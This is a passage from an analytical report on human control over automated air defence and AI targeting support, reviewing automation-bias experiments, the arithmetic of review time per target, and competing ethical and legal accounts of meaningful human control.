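Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that decades of automated air defence have changed what armed forces accept as human control. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied failures that brought down civilian and military aircraft, including those involving the Vincennes and Patriot. They argue that as designers hand more tasks to machines, the operator shifts from actively controlling the system to passively supervising it. This leaves the operator with a small but impossibly complex job, doing little most of the time but suddenly having to judge a fast system's output. Armed forces react to accidents by adjusting their tactics, without asking whether so much automation is appropriate. At least 89 militaries now use such systems, and operators' reduced role comes to look normal even though no government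 has openly agreed to it.

The two researchers worry that this unspoken norm will undercut the UN talks on autonomous weapons, because diplomats may debate a demanding standard while their armed forces follow a lower one. Watts later pressed the point in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the British Parliament, urging the government to acknowledge that weapons with automated functions are already in wide use and to learn from how states operate them.

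Their standard has three conditions besides the power to abort an attack. Operators must understand how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's output instead of trusting it too much. A Patriot crew cut off from other radars, and trained to trust software whose criteria did not fit the war, had little chance of meeting any of these conditions.

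Many states and experts reply that air defence operates within strict limits. It protects a ship or a base for a limited time, mostly against objects flying towards it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reject unrestrained autonomy, especially among civilians, but doubt that one rule should cover every weapon. They suggest that milder human control might be enough for certain defensive systems and for others in very limited settings. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* goes further and argues that a human in the loop sometimes makes a system work less well, as in ship self-defence at speeds no person can match. In such cases the appearance of control may distract people from better safeguards.

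The argument from speed is hard to answer when a missile is seconds away, because requiring a person's consent may mean losing the ship. Bode and Watts could accept that and still object to the same habits when a crew has several minutes. The Vincennes supports their claim that operators have impossible jobs better than it supports their worry about delegation, because the Aegis data were right and people replaced them with something worse. The accidents also don't establish that the standard has fallen. That would require evidence of a higher standard before automation, and gunners shot down friendly aircraft long before air defense was automated. After 2003 the Defense Science Board also asked for more operator control, which is some evidence against a steady decline, though Bode and Watts would probably count it as another adjustment of tactics.

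The claim that limits make automation safe is weaker, at least for Patriot. Its crews were permitted to fire only in narrow circumstances, but wrong labels made friendly aircraft appear to meet those conditions. Limits work better when they do not depend on classification. A ship's short-range gun, for example, can hit only what comes very close. Commanders can also change the mode, using automatic fire during a missile barrage and manual control when many friendly aircraft are flying nearby. In Kuwait in March 2026, missiles, drones and friendly jets were in the air during the same fight, so neither mode would have removed both the risk of missing an incoming weapon and the risk of shooting down a friendly jet.

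## What people do with a machine's label

A commander who switches from automatic fire to manual control relies on the operator to stop the shots the system would get wrong. The operator may fail by accepting a false hostile label. He may also reject good information, as the Vincennes crew did when it acted on its own reading of the airliner's altitude instead of the Aegis data. Or he may miss a danger because the machine gave no label or warning and he did not think to look.

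Psychologists call accepting a wrong label an error of commission and overlooking something the machine failed to label an error of omission, and treat both as forms of automation bias. They call rejecting good advice under-reliance, or algorithm aversion if the advice comes from a program. Correcting one error can easily cause another. For example, if officers tell a crew to distrust its display, the crew will probably accept fewer false labels but reject more correct ones. So a low rate of automation bias is an improvement only if under-reliance has not risen to match.

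### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports the most direct recent evidence, an experiment comparing future officers with civilians. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds, each with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, cadets answered, saw advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

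The researchers tested for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft. When the AI's advice was wrong in those rounds, cadets had about an 8% chance of changing their answer to match it, and civilians about 18%. Both figures are adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. Their statistics give little support to the AI part of this explanation, since neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it had a detectable effect after accounting for whether someone was a cadet. The gap may also exist because the cadets took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar, or because they were much better at the task. They scored 77% in practice, while the civilians scored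 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to reject advice. But practice scores did not predict the error either, so something else about the cadets probably matters too.

The civilians came from a larger survey in Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which gave the test to about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. Their willingness to follow an AI rose and then fell as their knowledge and experience of AI increased. The predicted chance of a change was 20% for people with the least, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much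 they understand.

These percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the curve measures reliance rather than automation bias. The pattern is also weak, since the factors in the researchers' models explain only 1 or 2% of the variation in who changed an answer. Among people who had done badly during practice, those with little AI background changed to the right answer only about half the time, while those with the most background did so nearly 70% of the time. The latter group seems to have been better at telling which advice to take.

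### Following a robot that answered at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher rates of acceptance. Participants played drone operators. They saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with an ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that a mistake could mean killing children. The robot told participants it was fallible, but nobody told them that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

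| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The last figure is worse than a coin toss. Participants' first answers were usually right, so the robot was usually wrong when it randomly contradicted them.

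The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. Online participants reversed 65% of their answers with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box, compared with 68 or 69% with robots that talked. A symbol on an air-defence display may therefore be persuasive without any human features.

Were these people being careless? Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 on average, and their own at 2.85. Suppose that someone who is right 65% of the time believes the robot is right 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the chance that the robot is right is

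(0.35 × 0.8) ÷ (0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.2) = 68%

Changing the answer is sensible given that belief, but the belief was mistaken. Participants could not test it because nobody told them which answers had been right. An analyst who approves targets may also go months without learning which decisions were right.

Holbrook and colleagues have therefore shown that people readily trust an untested machine when their own evidence is weak. Whether people ignore good evidence is a slightly different question, which the easier rounds of the cadet experiment test better. The gap between 8% and 67% is also partly due to how the researchers counted. The cadet figure appears to include rounds in which the wrong advice matched the cadet's own wrong answer, so the cadet had nothing to change, while the robot figure covers only disagreements.

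### Do people reject good advice more often?

*What is Human in Judgment?* also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. It concludes that people are much more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, but these percentages do not seem to measure what that conclusion requires. If the conclusion is right, armed forces should worry first about people relying too little on AI advice.

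The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, which should give roughly 520 easier rounds with advice. The paper counts 516, so it must include nearly all of them, even those where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. The advice was right in about half, or 258, and the paper records 229 of these as rejections. But if cadets were initially wrong about a quarter of the time, as in the practice rounds, they had a mistake to correct in only 60 or so of the 258. Most of the 229 were presumably cadets who were right, received advice confirming it, and kept their answer. There may still have been plenty of real rejections among the rest, but we can't work out how many from the 44%.

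Better evidence of under-reliance comes from a non-military task. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, had people screen X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants relied too little on both. Some of what looks like distrust of machines may therefore be ordinary reluctance to take advice.

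People's confidence in their own ability also affects whether they follow a machine's advice. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice round wrong changed over 25% of their answers when an AI advised them, while those with perfect practice scores changed 18%. Skilled operators are right to change fewer answers, but the same confidence can lead them to reject corrections they need. Holbrook and colleagues found that people who kept their answers had initially rated their confidence at about 66 out of 100, compared with about 49 for those who changed theirs.

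People are warier still when the advice is openly moral. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, compared a robot with a human as adviser on ethical decisions in military scenarios. Participants in the robot group often doubted the robot's authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None reported following it blindly, though few people would describe their own decision that way. Some thought it useful for information but not for advice. In targeting, information and moral judgement are harder to separate, because a label of "hostile" already reflects a commander's judgement about how much evidence is enough. An officer who would refuse a machine's advice on whether to kill may accept its label without noticing that it reflects this judgement.

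### When the machine gives no warning

The aircraft experiments could not test errors of omission, because participants had no chance to revise their answers in rounds without advice. Researchers therefore could not learn whether the absence of a warning had made participants less careful. Yet omission may be the more important failure in planned strikes, since some Central Command personnel reportedly relied on Maven to warn them of stale intelligence.

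A reviewer can examine a hostile symbol, but nothing prompts a review when the symbol is missing. Experience makes the problem worse. In the invented radar example, only one "harmless" label in about 1,900 was wrong. An operator who saw 100 such labels a day would see a wrong one about every 19 days, and might never find out. Between errors, checking tracks labeled "harmless" would look like wasted effort.

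Ideally, an operator would base trust in a hostile label on how often such labels are right, and confidence that an unmarked track is safe on how many attackers the system misses. In practice people mix the two judgments. In laboratory tests, false alarms have made participants less willing both to act on an alarm and to trust the aid when it gave none.

More accurate software may increase the share of its mistakes that people miss. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The more accurate aid may still lead to fewer wrong decisions in total, because it makes fewer errors for people to miss. But the people reviewing its output may be less alert than the buyer expects.

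### What changes how far people rely on a label

Telling people how reliable the aid is seems to help. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises Canadian experiments on this by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands and by Neyedli and colleagues. Participants used a simulated version of a device that some armies have developed for infantry. It sends a laser query from a rifle, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As with aircraft, the lack of a reply does not prove that the target is an enemy.

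The researchers recorded how often participants correctly shot enemies and how often they wrongly shot friends. From these rates they separately calculated how well each participant could tell enemies from friends and how ready he was to shoot. They could then compare that readiness with the best level, given the share of enemies, the severity of each mistake and the device's reliability. A participant relied too much on the device if he shot too readily when no reply came, and too little if he held back too often.

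Participants were poor at estimating the aid's reliability when they weren't told it. How much they relied on the aid depended on how much they trusted it, and that trust did not always match its reliability. Their reliance became appropriate when the researchers told them how reliable the aid actually was. In the later experiment, by Neyedli and colleagues, participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined its reliability with the identification than when it showed the two separately.

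This remedy works only if somebody knows the true figure. The cadets in the 2025 experiment changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Comparable civilians changed their answers at almost the same rate under both descriptions. The cadets were paying attention to the description, which the researchers see as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the advice was equally good in both cases, so their attention gained them nothing. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, similarly found that 41 people in a target-detection task were more willing to comply with an aid presented as expert and highly confident. Listening carefully to a stated reliability protects people when the figure is accurate, but it also makes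 them easier to mislead with a wrong one, such as the 90% confidence of the Air Force's experimental program.

The advice in these experiments was little more than "friend" or "enemy", whereas a language model can also supply an argument. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research suggesting that explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Horowitz and Kahn gave an early example of an error that such trust might let through: a model may attribute a nonexistent article to a real author. A reviewer who judges a drafted target file by how well it reads would miss this kind of error. The aircraft experiments are therefore better evidence about symbols on a display than about written recommendations.

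#### Pressure and high stakes

In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) writes that automation bias increases under the pressure and stress typical of war, citing a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. This is plausible because checking takes time and attention, and a busy operator has little of either. But the nine-country survey does not isolate the effect of time pressure, because its harder rounds had both tighter time limits and more of the aircraft hidden. Participants followed an AI about 3.5 percentage points more often in those rounds, but someone who can see less of an aircraft should rely more on advice even with unlimited time.

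It is also unclear whether people rely on automation more or less when the stakes are high. Horowitz and Kahn describe earlier research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose, but Pearson et al. (2016) describe a study by Lyons and Stokes in which participants relied more on automation in riskier scenarios. Pearson et al. criticise that study for having only 40 participants and a human adviser whose recommendations may have been inconsistent. Holbrook and colleagues told all their participants that lives were at stake, so they had no low-stakes group for comparison.

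#### Who speaks first

In the cadet, nine-country and robot experiments, participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. With most of the systems in this report, the reviewer first sees the label, as a symbol or a box around a vehicle, and then looks for reasons to accept or reject it. A reviewer who starts from the label may never form an independent opinion that could conflict with it. If so, the experiments probably understate how often people accept wrong labels in actual use.

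What people hear before a task can also influence them. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the soldiers they met were hostile. When the researchers warned them of a general threat beforehand, they reported more hostile contacts. They did not become significantly better at recognising real enemies, and they wrongly identified friends or neutrals as hostile slightly more often, though this increase was only marginally significant. An intelligence briefing might have the same effect on a crew before any label appears on the screen.

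In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. The errors did not decrease, and participants extended the bias to ambiguous cases. Reviewers who train on a model's labels may therefore learn its errors and later agree with it because they share them.

#### Blame for overruling a machine

An officer who accepts a false label can point to the software, its test results and the procedure. If he overrules a correct one, he has to defend his own judgement, perhaps to the families of people on his ship. This gives him a reason to accept the label even when he has doubts.

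On the other hand, *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. That should encourage officers to hold fire, and Holbrook and colleagues did find that participants were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally". But what counts as inaction depends on the setting. In a staff that passes along hundreds of targets, approving one may feel like letting the work continue, while objecting is an action that an officer has to explain.

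*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* hypothesizes that holding operators accountable may reduce over-compliance. This seems more likely if they are accountable for checking the evidence than if they are accountable only for following the procedure, since the procedure may be to accept the machine's label.

### Students, soldiers and trained crews

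Results from students and online volunteers show which errors are possible, but their percentages should not be applied to serving crews. Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform differently on the aircraft task, but three years later cadets did perform differently. *Leading the Convoy* also found that military and civilian participants perceived the same simulated situation differently and made different decisions.

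Cadets are closer to the military personnel who would use these systems, but they are not experienced operators. These cadets were volunteers from an introductory international relations course, 45% of those invited finished the survey, and none faced consequences for their answers.

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* tested 12 military police soldiers under more realistic conditions. They fired live ammunition from M16 rifles fitted with an identification aid that was right either 100% or 60% of the time, while goggles obscured their vision to different degrees. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability affected the soldiers' decisions, but with so few participants, the size of any effect is uncertain.

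Training could make crews either more or less likely to reject a wrong label. It makes them better at recognising aircraft, which gives them grounds to reject one. But the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their software, and long experience with a system that is usually right may reinforce that habit. The accidents described earlier include cases where crews accepted wrong machine labels and cases where they rejected correct machine data. We can't infer from these accidents which error is more common, because investigators rarely examine the occasions when a crew handled a label well.

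### When a reviewer improves on the machine

A reviewer who catches some wrong labels may still make the results worse by overturning correct ones. Let a be the share of the machine's labels that are right, c the share of wrong labels that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of right labels that the reviewer spoils. Review increases the number of correct labels only if

c × (1 − a) > s × a

Suppose a machine labels 100 contacts and gets 80 right. If a reviewer corrects 10 of the 20 errors but wrongly changes 5% of the correct labels, or 4, the final total is 86 right. If the reviewer still corrects 10 errors but wrongly changes 15% of the correct labels, or 12, the total falls to 78, which is worse than the machine alone.

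To improve on a machine that is right 80% of the time, a reviewer must therefore correct wrong labels at more than four times the rate at which he changes right ones. At 95% accuracy, the rate must be more than 19 times as high. So the more accurate the machine is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on its labels using the same evidence. This favours giving reviewers different evidence, such as a newer photograph or a radio call, over asking them to look more closely at the same screen.

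The formula also counts every error equally, whereas taking one school off a target list may justify postponing several strikes on real military sites.

### How long each target gets

Reviewers need time to look at anything beyond the label. In September 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, fears that human judgement is becoming procedural rather than reflective as machines produce recommendations faster than people can question them. A simple calculation shows when that is likely:

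minutes per target = reviewers × minutes worked by each ÷ targets

In a 12-hour shift with 1,000 targets to review, 50 reviewers can spend 36 minutes on each target and 10 reviewers can spend about 7. The table gives other cases for the same shift.

| Reviewers | 200 targets | 1,000 targets | 5,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 minutes | 7.2 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 50 | 180 minutes | 36 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
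| 100 | 360 minutes | 72 minutes | 14.4 minutes |

These are upper limits, because they assume reviewers take no breaks and do nothing else. If two people must examine each target separately, each person has half as long per target. Targets also arrive unevenly. If 200 of the 1,000 come in during one hour, 50 reviewers have 15 minutes per target unless some can wait.

The number of strikes in a day can't be used directly in the formula, because staff may have reviewed many of the targets earlier. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Ten reviewers working 12-hour shifts would have had 72 minutes per target if they had spent the ten days beforehand on them, but only about 7 minutes if they had spent a single day. To know how long reviewers had, outsiders would need the number of reviewers, the dates they worked, and how many targets they examined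 and rejected. Reports of individual reviews are also open to dispute. One Israeli officer spoke of about 20 seconds per person. *What is Human in Judgment?*, citing a Washington Post article, considers the early reports of reviews lasting seconds probably incorrect and attributes errors to the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

An average review time can also hide a sensible decision to spend longer on some cases than others. If ten reviewers with 1,000 targets spend two minutes on each of 800 clear cases, they have 28 minutes for each of the other 200. This is much better than spending about seven minutes on every target, provided that the reviewers know which cases are clear. But a falsely labelled target with an old, tidy file and no warning would probably get only two minutes.

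## What counts as control over a system that does not fire

Suppose that, late in a long shift, a major receives a file from a program that lists a building as an ammunition store and recommends it as a target. The file has a recent satellite picture, a recommended bomb suited to the target and a low estimate of civilian harm. A clinic moved into the building three years ago, but nobody updated the entry, and the screen does not show how old the entry is. The major has two minutes to decide because her superiors expect 30 files an hour. She is allowed to refuse, but she sees a building at the location given in the file and approves the strike. Accounts of human control differ on whether she controlled this use of force, and even those that hold she did not differ on who should have done what.

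### The last decision

On the simplest account she had control, because a person with authority ordered the strike and could have stopped it. This account has much in its favor. It gives inspectors a clear test, whether a person approved the strike, and it identifies someone who has to answer for it. It also treats software like any other source that commanders take largely on trust. Anyone who requires more than a final decision has to specify how much more, which is hard. The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't specify the amount either.

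Under this account, the major's behavior makes no difference to how much control she has. She would have had just as much with ten seconds, or with the picture switched off, so the account doesn't help an army decide what kind of review to provide.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, give the person three jobs: to catch failures that the system will not correct, to answer for the outcome, and to ensure that a moral agent takes decisions about life and death. They argue that decision support needs further safeguards even though a human always decides, because haste, overload and pressure from superiors can leave only a façade of control. The major can answer for the strike, and perhaps she counts as the moral agent who decided on it, but she would take the blame for a failure that she had almost no chance of catching.

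### Extending control to whatever shapes the decision

Amoroso and colleagues therefore extend meaningful human control from weapons to decision support. They adapt the Red Cross's 2021 position on autonomous weapons, under which users must be able to judge whether a weapon will keep to legitimate targets, and to intervene if it does not. For decision support, the people deciding must be in a position to do four things:

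- assess whether what the system has inferred is true
- form a considered and well-informed judgement about its recommendations
- evaluate the likely real effects of acting on them
- filter its information and advice.

The major can do only the last of these, and only in the limited sense that she can press "reject". She cannot see from a picture of a roof what is under it. She cannot judge the effects any better, because the estimate of civilian harm was based on the label. Excellent test results would not help much either because, as the paper points out, they measure a system's overall accuracy and do not predict what it will do in a particular case.

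The paper also distinguishes between two reasons for a shortage of time. Leaders facing a nuclear missile are short of time whatever they do. Advocates of AI in early warning hope it will give them more, but the leaders might need all the extra time to check whether the warning was right. In Gaza, superiors reportedly created the shortage by expecting people to keep up with the software. One intelligence source said that staff felt judged by how many targets they generated. The major's case is the second kind, since the building could not move. Whoever set the rate of 30 files an hour is partly responsible for the failure.

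The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from the principle that the law binds people, not systems, so a person must judge whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC wants to preserve human control and judgement in any decision that puts life, liberty or dignity at risk, including decisions to detain. It suggests that some software could protect civilians by recognising distinctive emblems or warning forces that people are present. But it calls someone who attacks based only on a system's output a "human rubber stamp". Users must compare the output with all other information reasonably available, and forces should consider deliberately slowing down at certain points. The major looked at both a label and a picture, but the picture could not have contradicted the label. If the clinic had a public telephone listing, the ICRC's rule would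 have required someone to look for it.

In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch goes further and joins the Stop Killer Robots campaign in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Before lifting it, states would have to ensure, among other things, meaningful human control over all systems used in military operations, at a speed and scale within their users' cognitive capacity. The reasoning fits the major well, because she applied the law to a description that she could not test and might be, as Human Rights Watch puts it, "wrong in ways the interface does not disclose".

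A moratorium would have saved the clinic only if AI had produced the label or the recommendation. If an analyst typed "ammunition store" into a database ten years ago and a clerk copied it onto the list, the major could approve the same strike in the same two minutes with no AI involved. The condition that Amoroso and colleagues propose is also limited to inferences by AI. This gap matters because the error in Minab seems to have begun with an outdated database entry. The ICRC's rule comes closest to covering such cases, since a user who consults every available source will also test an old entry.

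It is also unclear whether "the basis" means the only basis or any part of it. If it means any part, the moratorium might also stop planners from using software that warns them a target looks like a clinic. None of these accounts sets the share of errors a reviewer has to catch, so a person "in a position to assess" labels might catch one false label in ten or nine in ten.

### Tracking and tracing

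In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different approach, based on the link between human reasons and what a system does. They built on the idea that people control an action when the mechanism behind it is their own and responds to reasons. Wood (2026), a critic of their account, describes its two conditions. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Under "tracing", its actions must be traceable to at least one person involved who properly understands what is morally at stake and their own responsibility for it.

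We can test for tracking by asking what happens when a relevant reason changes. A clinic moved into the building three years ago, which is about as strong a reason not to bomb it as there could be, yet the label, the recommendation and the harm estimate all stayed the same. Tracking had failed long before the major opened the file, and two hours with it would not have fixed that. This diagnosis is more useful than "she was rushed" because it directs attention to how the organisation keeps its labels current.

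Tracing is harder to apply. The major understands that she answers for what she approves, but she does not know how the label came about. The people who run the database know that entries go out of date, but they do not approve strikes. This case does not meet the tracing condition if one person must understand both the system and their responsibility for the strike, but almost any large organisation will meet it if that understanding can be spread across several people.

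A strike can also satisfy one condition and fail the other. If CNN's sources are right about Minab, senior officers saw a warning that records were old and approved them anyway. They presumably understood the risk and their own role, so the tracing condition looks satisfied, but tracking plainly failed because the label did not match what the building was. Satisfying the tracing condition can ensure that someone is answerable for a strike without making a wrong strike less likely.

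Wood thinks that tracking demands too much. His thermostat keeps his office at a set temperature. If a colleague who might fall ill in the cold visits, the thermostat cannot respond to that reason to warm the room. Wood still controls the thermostat, but he has used that control carelessly. Similarly, a gust of wind that deflects a bullet does not show that the shooter had no control over the weapon.

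These objections are good when a machine carries out a decision that someone has already made, but weaker against a classifier. A thermostat can do its job without detecting who is visiting, but the label "ammunition store" is useful only if the building is one. Wood himself includes facts such as "this object is a tank" among those that matter for the two conditions. His point about the wind does rule out a strict reading of tracking, on which any single error would prove a loss of control. A sensible version would measure how reliably and how quickly labels change when the facts do.

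### Setting the limits in advance

Wood mainly objects to the demand that a person oversee each attack as it happens. He accepts that weapons need meaningful human control, but argues that people can exercise it beforehand through their choice of weapon, place, time and target criteria. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, sound and ground vibration and cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can send it out at night, away from building sites. Wood then considers the weapon under control, even if nobody can call it back. He regards a requirement for live oversight as a disguised ban that would also rule out existing missile defences.

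On Wood's account, people have less control when they use decision support than when they use autonomous weapons. He distinguishes between systems that extend a person's will and systems that people offload it onto, and he treats AI decision support as the typical case of offloading. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to think about the situation first, whereas someone who receives a recommendation starts from the machine's answer. Wood calls people who simply defer to that answer "meat-robots pressing buttons". The major who personally approved a strike therefore had less control than an officer who sent an autonomous weapon into a carefully chosen patch of desert.

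That reverses the usual ranking. It seems right about these two officers, but less clearly so about the two kinds of machine. Wood considers the objection that a senior officer does the same thing when setting the parameters of a recommendation program as when setting those of a weapon. He replies that the weapon's user has to consider the whole engagement in advance, while the user of decision support gets involved only after the machine has given its answer. But a staff can change that order, for instance by making reviewers record their own view first, and Wood concedes that design and training affect whether people offload their will at all.

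His idea about advance limits helps the major more than his pessimism about her software. If her commander had ruled a month earlier that no site could go on the list unless someone had confirmed its use within the past year, the clinic would have stayed off it. Two minutes might then have been enough for many of the other files. However, commanders can write such rules only for errors they foresee. A rule about age does not catch a new but wrong entry. A rule that depends on the label, such as "never strike a medical site", fails when the label is wrong, as the Patriot crews' restriction to missile targets did.

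### Command over the whole organisation

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would drop the word "control". They take it to mean directly overseeing a system's actions and being able to intervene in them, which they think wastes the advantages of autonomy. They would instead draw on mission command, an approach that most Western armed forces profess. A commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out how to do the job. Hepworth and colleagues would give machines a similar role to those subordinates. Accountability would rest less on one operator's ability to override a machine and more on the controls and norms of the whole team, at the level of the military unit.

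Nobody could properly check 30 files an hour. If the army punished only the major, the people who set that rate, bought the software and neglected the database would carry on as before. Holding the whole unit accountable could reach all of them.

But armies developed mission command for people. A lieutenant who doubts that a building is an ammunition store can ask, object or go and look. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not carry over to machines. A clear statement of purpose does not correct a wrong label either. If the order is to destroy ammunition stores and spare clinics, a program that recommends striking a building wrongly labelled as an ammunition store has still followed the order, given its data.

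The researchers' own fictional example shows another limit. An uncrewed vehicle is taking a wounded soldier to hospital, with orders to notify the commander of any route change that adds more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour, the radio fails, and the vehicle goes ahead. The commander approves the detour when the message arrives. Late approval works here because the commander could still have reversed the detour, but it would not help the patients of a clinic that had already been struck.

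There is also a risk that when a unit shares responsibility, no individual will bear it. Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is no real gap in responsibility, because a chain of human decisions always leads up to a system's use. The chain surely exists, but each person in it may be able to shift responsibility to the next.

### Which conditions a label can defeat unnoticed

Although these accounts disagree, they rely on much the same conditions. Hepworth and colleagues take four from earlier reviews: trained users with clear information, the means and time to intervene, a well-tested and predictable system, and accountability throughout the system's life. For the person approving a strike, the conditions in the various accounts can be reduced to knowledge, time, alternatives, the power to refuse, and answerability. Testing matters to that person mainly because it shows how far to trust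 a label. A wrong label affects some of these five conditions much more than others.

| Condition | Effect of the wrong label | Would the major notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The question of what the building is looks settled | No, because the file looks complete |
| Time | Two minutes seem enough | She knows she is hurried, but not that this file needs longer |
| Alternatives | She chooses between bombs and times, and does not think of finding out more | Rarely, because nothing on the screen suggests it |
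| Power to refuse | She keeps the power but sees no reason to use it | No, because nobody has taken anything away |
| Answerability | The record shows a strike on an ammunition store | Not until someone outside the process objects |

Knowledge matters most, because the other conditions depend on it. Someone who does not know that a label is doubtful will not ask for more time, look for other options or refuse. The power to refuse is probably the easiest condition for an armed force to demonstrate to outsiders, but someone who has that power may not use it if they believe a wrong label.

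Human Rights Watch lists several reasons why users cannot tell how an output arose. One is that the algorithm is opaque and gives no readable reasoning. The others are that nobody knows what data went in, components interact in unexpected ways, the details are secret, and there is too little documentation, training or time. These could all apply equally to a database that people filled in by hand.

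Loss of answerability may stay hidden the longest. If the analysts who assess the damage start from the same file, they will record that the strike destroyed an ammunition store. The strike then counts as a success and may become a reason to trust the next label.

### When the output is only a display or a friendly label

Hepworth and colleagues observe that a program that merges sensor data into a shared picture influences commanders, but so does all the other information they see. If influence alone justified strict control, armies would need strict control over weather forecasts too. It makes more sense to scale control to the likely consequences of an error.

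Scaling also lets reviewers spend less time on labels for fuel deliveries and more on those that will support a strike. Requiring strict control of everything would in practice leave every reviewer with only two minutes, as the major had.

Human Rights Watch demands meaningful human control over all systems used in military operations and asks states to prioritize the uses of greatest humanitarian concern. Read literally, the demand would also cover a system that schedules repairs. The ICRC's threshold of risk to life, liberty or dignity is easier to apply.

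Friendly labels need control too, even though they usually stop people from shooting. An attacker wrongly labelled friendly can come close, and even correct friendly labels affect how people see whatever is nearby. Suppose all ten vehicles in a column are friendly, but the display marks one as "unknown" because its beacon is broken. A gunner may conclude that an enemy vehicle has joined the column, even though no label on the screen is false. How strict control should be therefore depends on what people will do with the whole picture, which is hard to judge from the wording of any one label.

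The main difficulty with scaling is that the people who create a label may not know what the consequences of an error will be. Suppose an army surveys a city to plan relief deliveries, and its software marks each building as occupied or empty. One "empty" label in ten is wrong, and each error means a missed delivery. Two years later, planners load the survey into a targeting platform and use it to estimate civilian deaths. The software and its error rate are the same, but a wrong "empty" label can now get a family killed. The army's checks on the survey were reasonable for relief deliveries but far too lax for bombing.

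The ICRC recommends that developers re-test a system whenever its intended use changes, and that armed forces use it only for tasks they have tested it for. The principle is sound, but it depends on somebody noticing the change. On a platform that merges well over a hundred data sources, a label can acquire a new use without anyone deciding that it should. No staff has time to close this gap by checking every label from the start as though it would lead to a strike.

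A workable compromise is to record the source, date and original purpose of every label, which takes little effort, and to examine a label fully when someone first wants to rely on it for the use of force. By then the analyst may have left and the evidence may be gone, so the examination may establish only that nobody knows whether the label is justified. Even that finding is more than the major had, and it would have given her a reason to refuse.

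### What people in nine countries think

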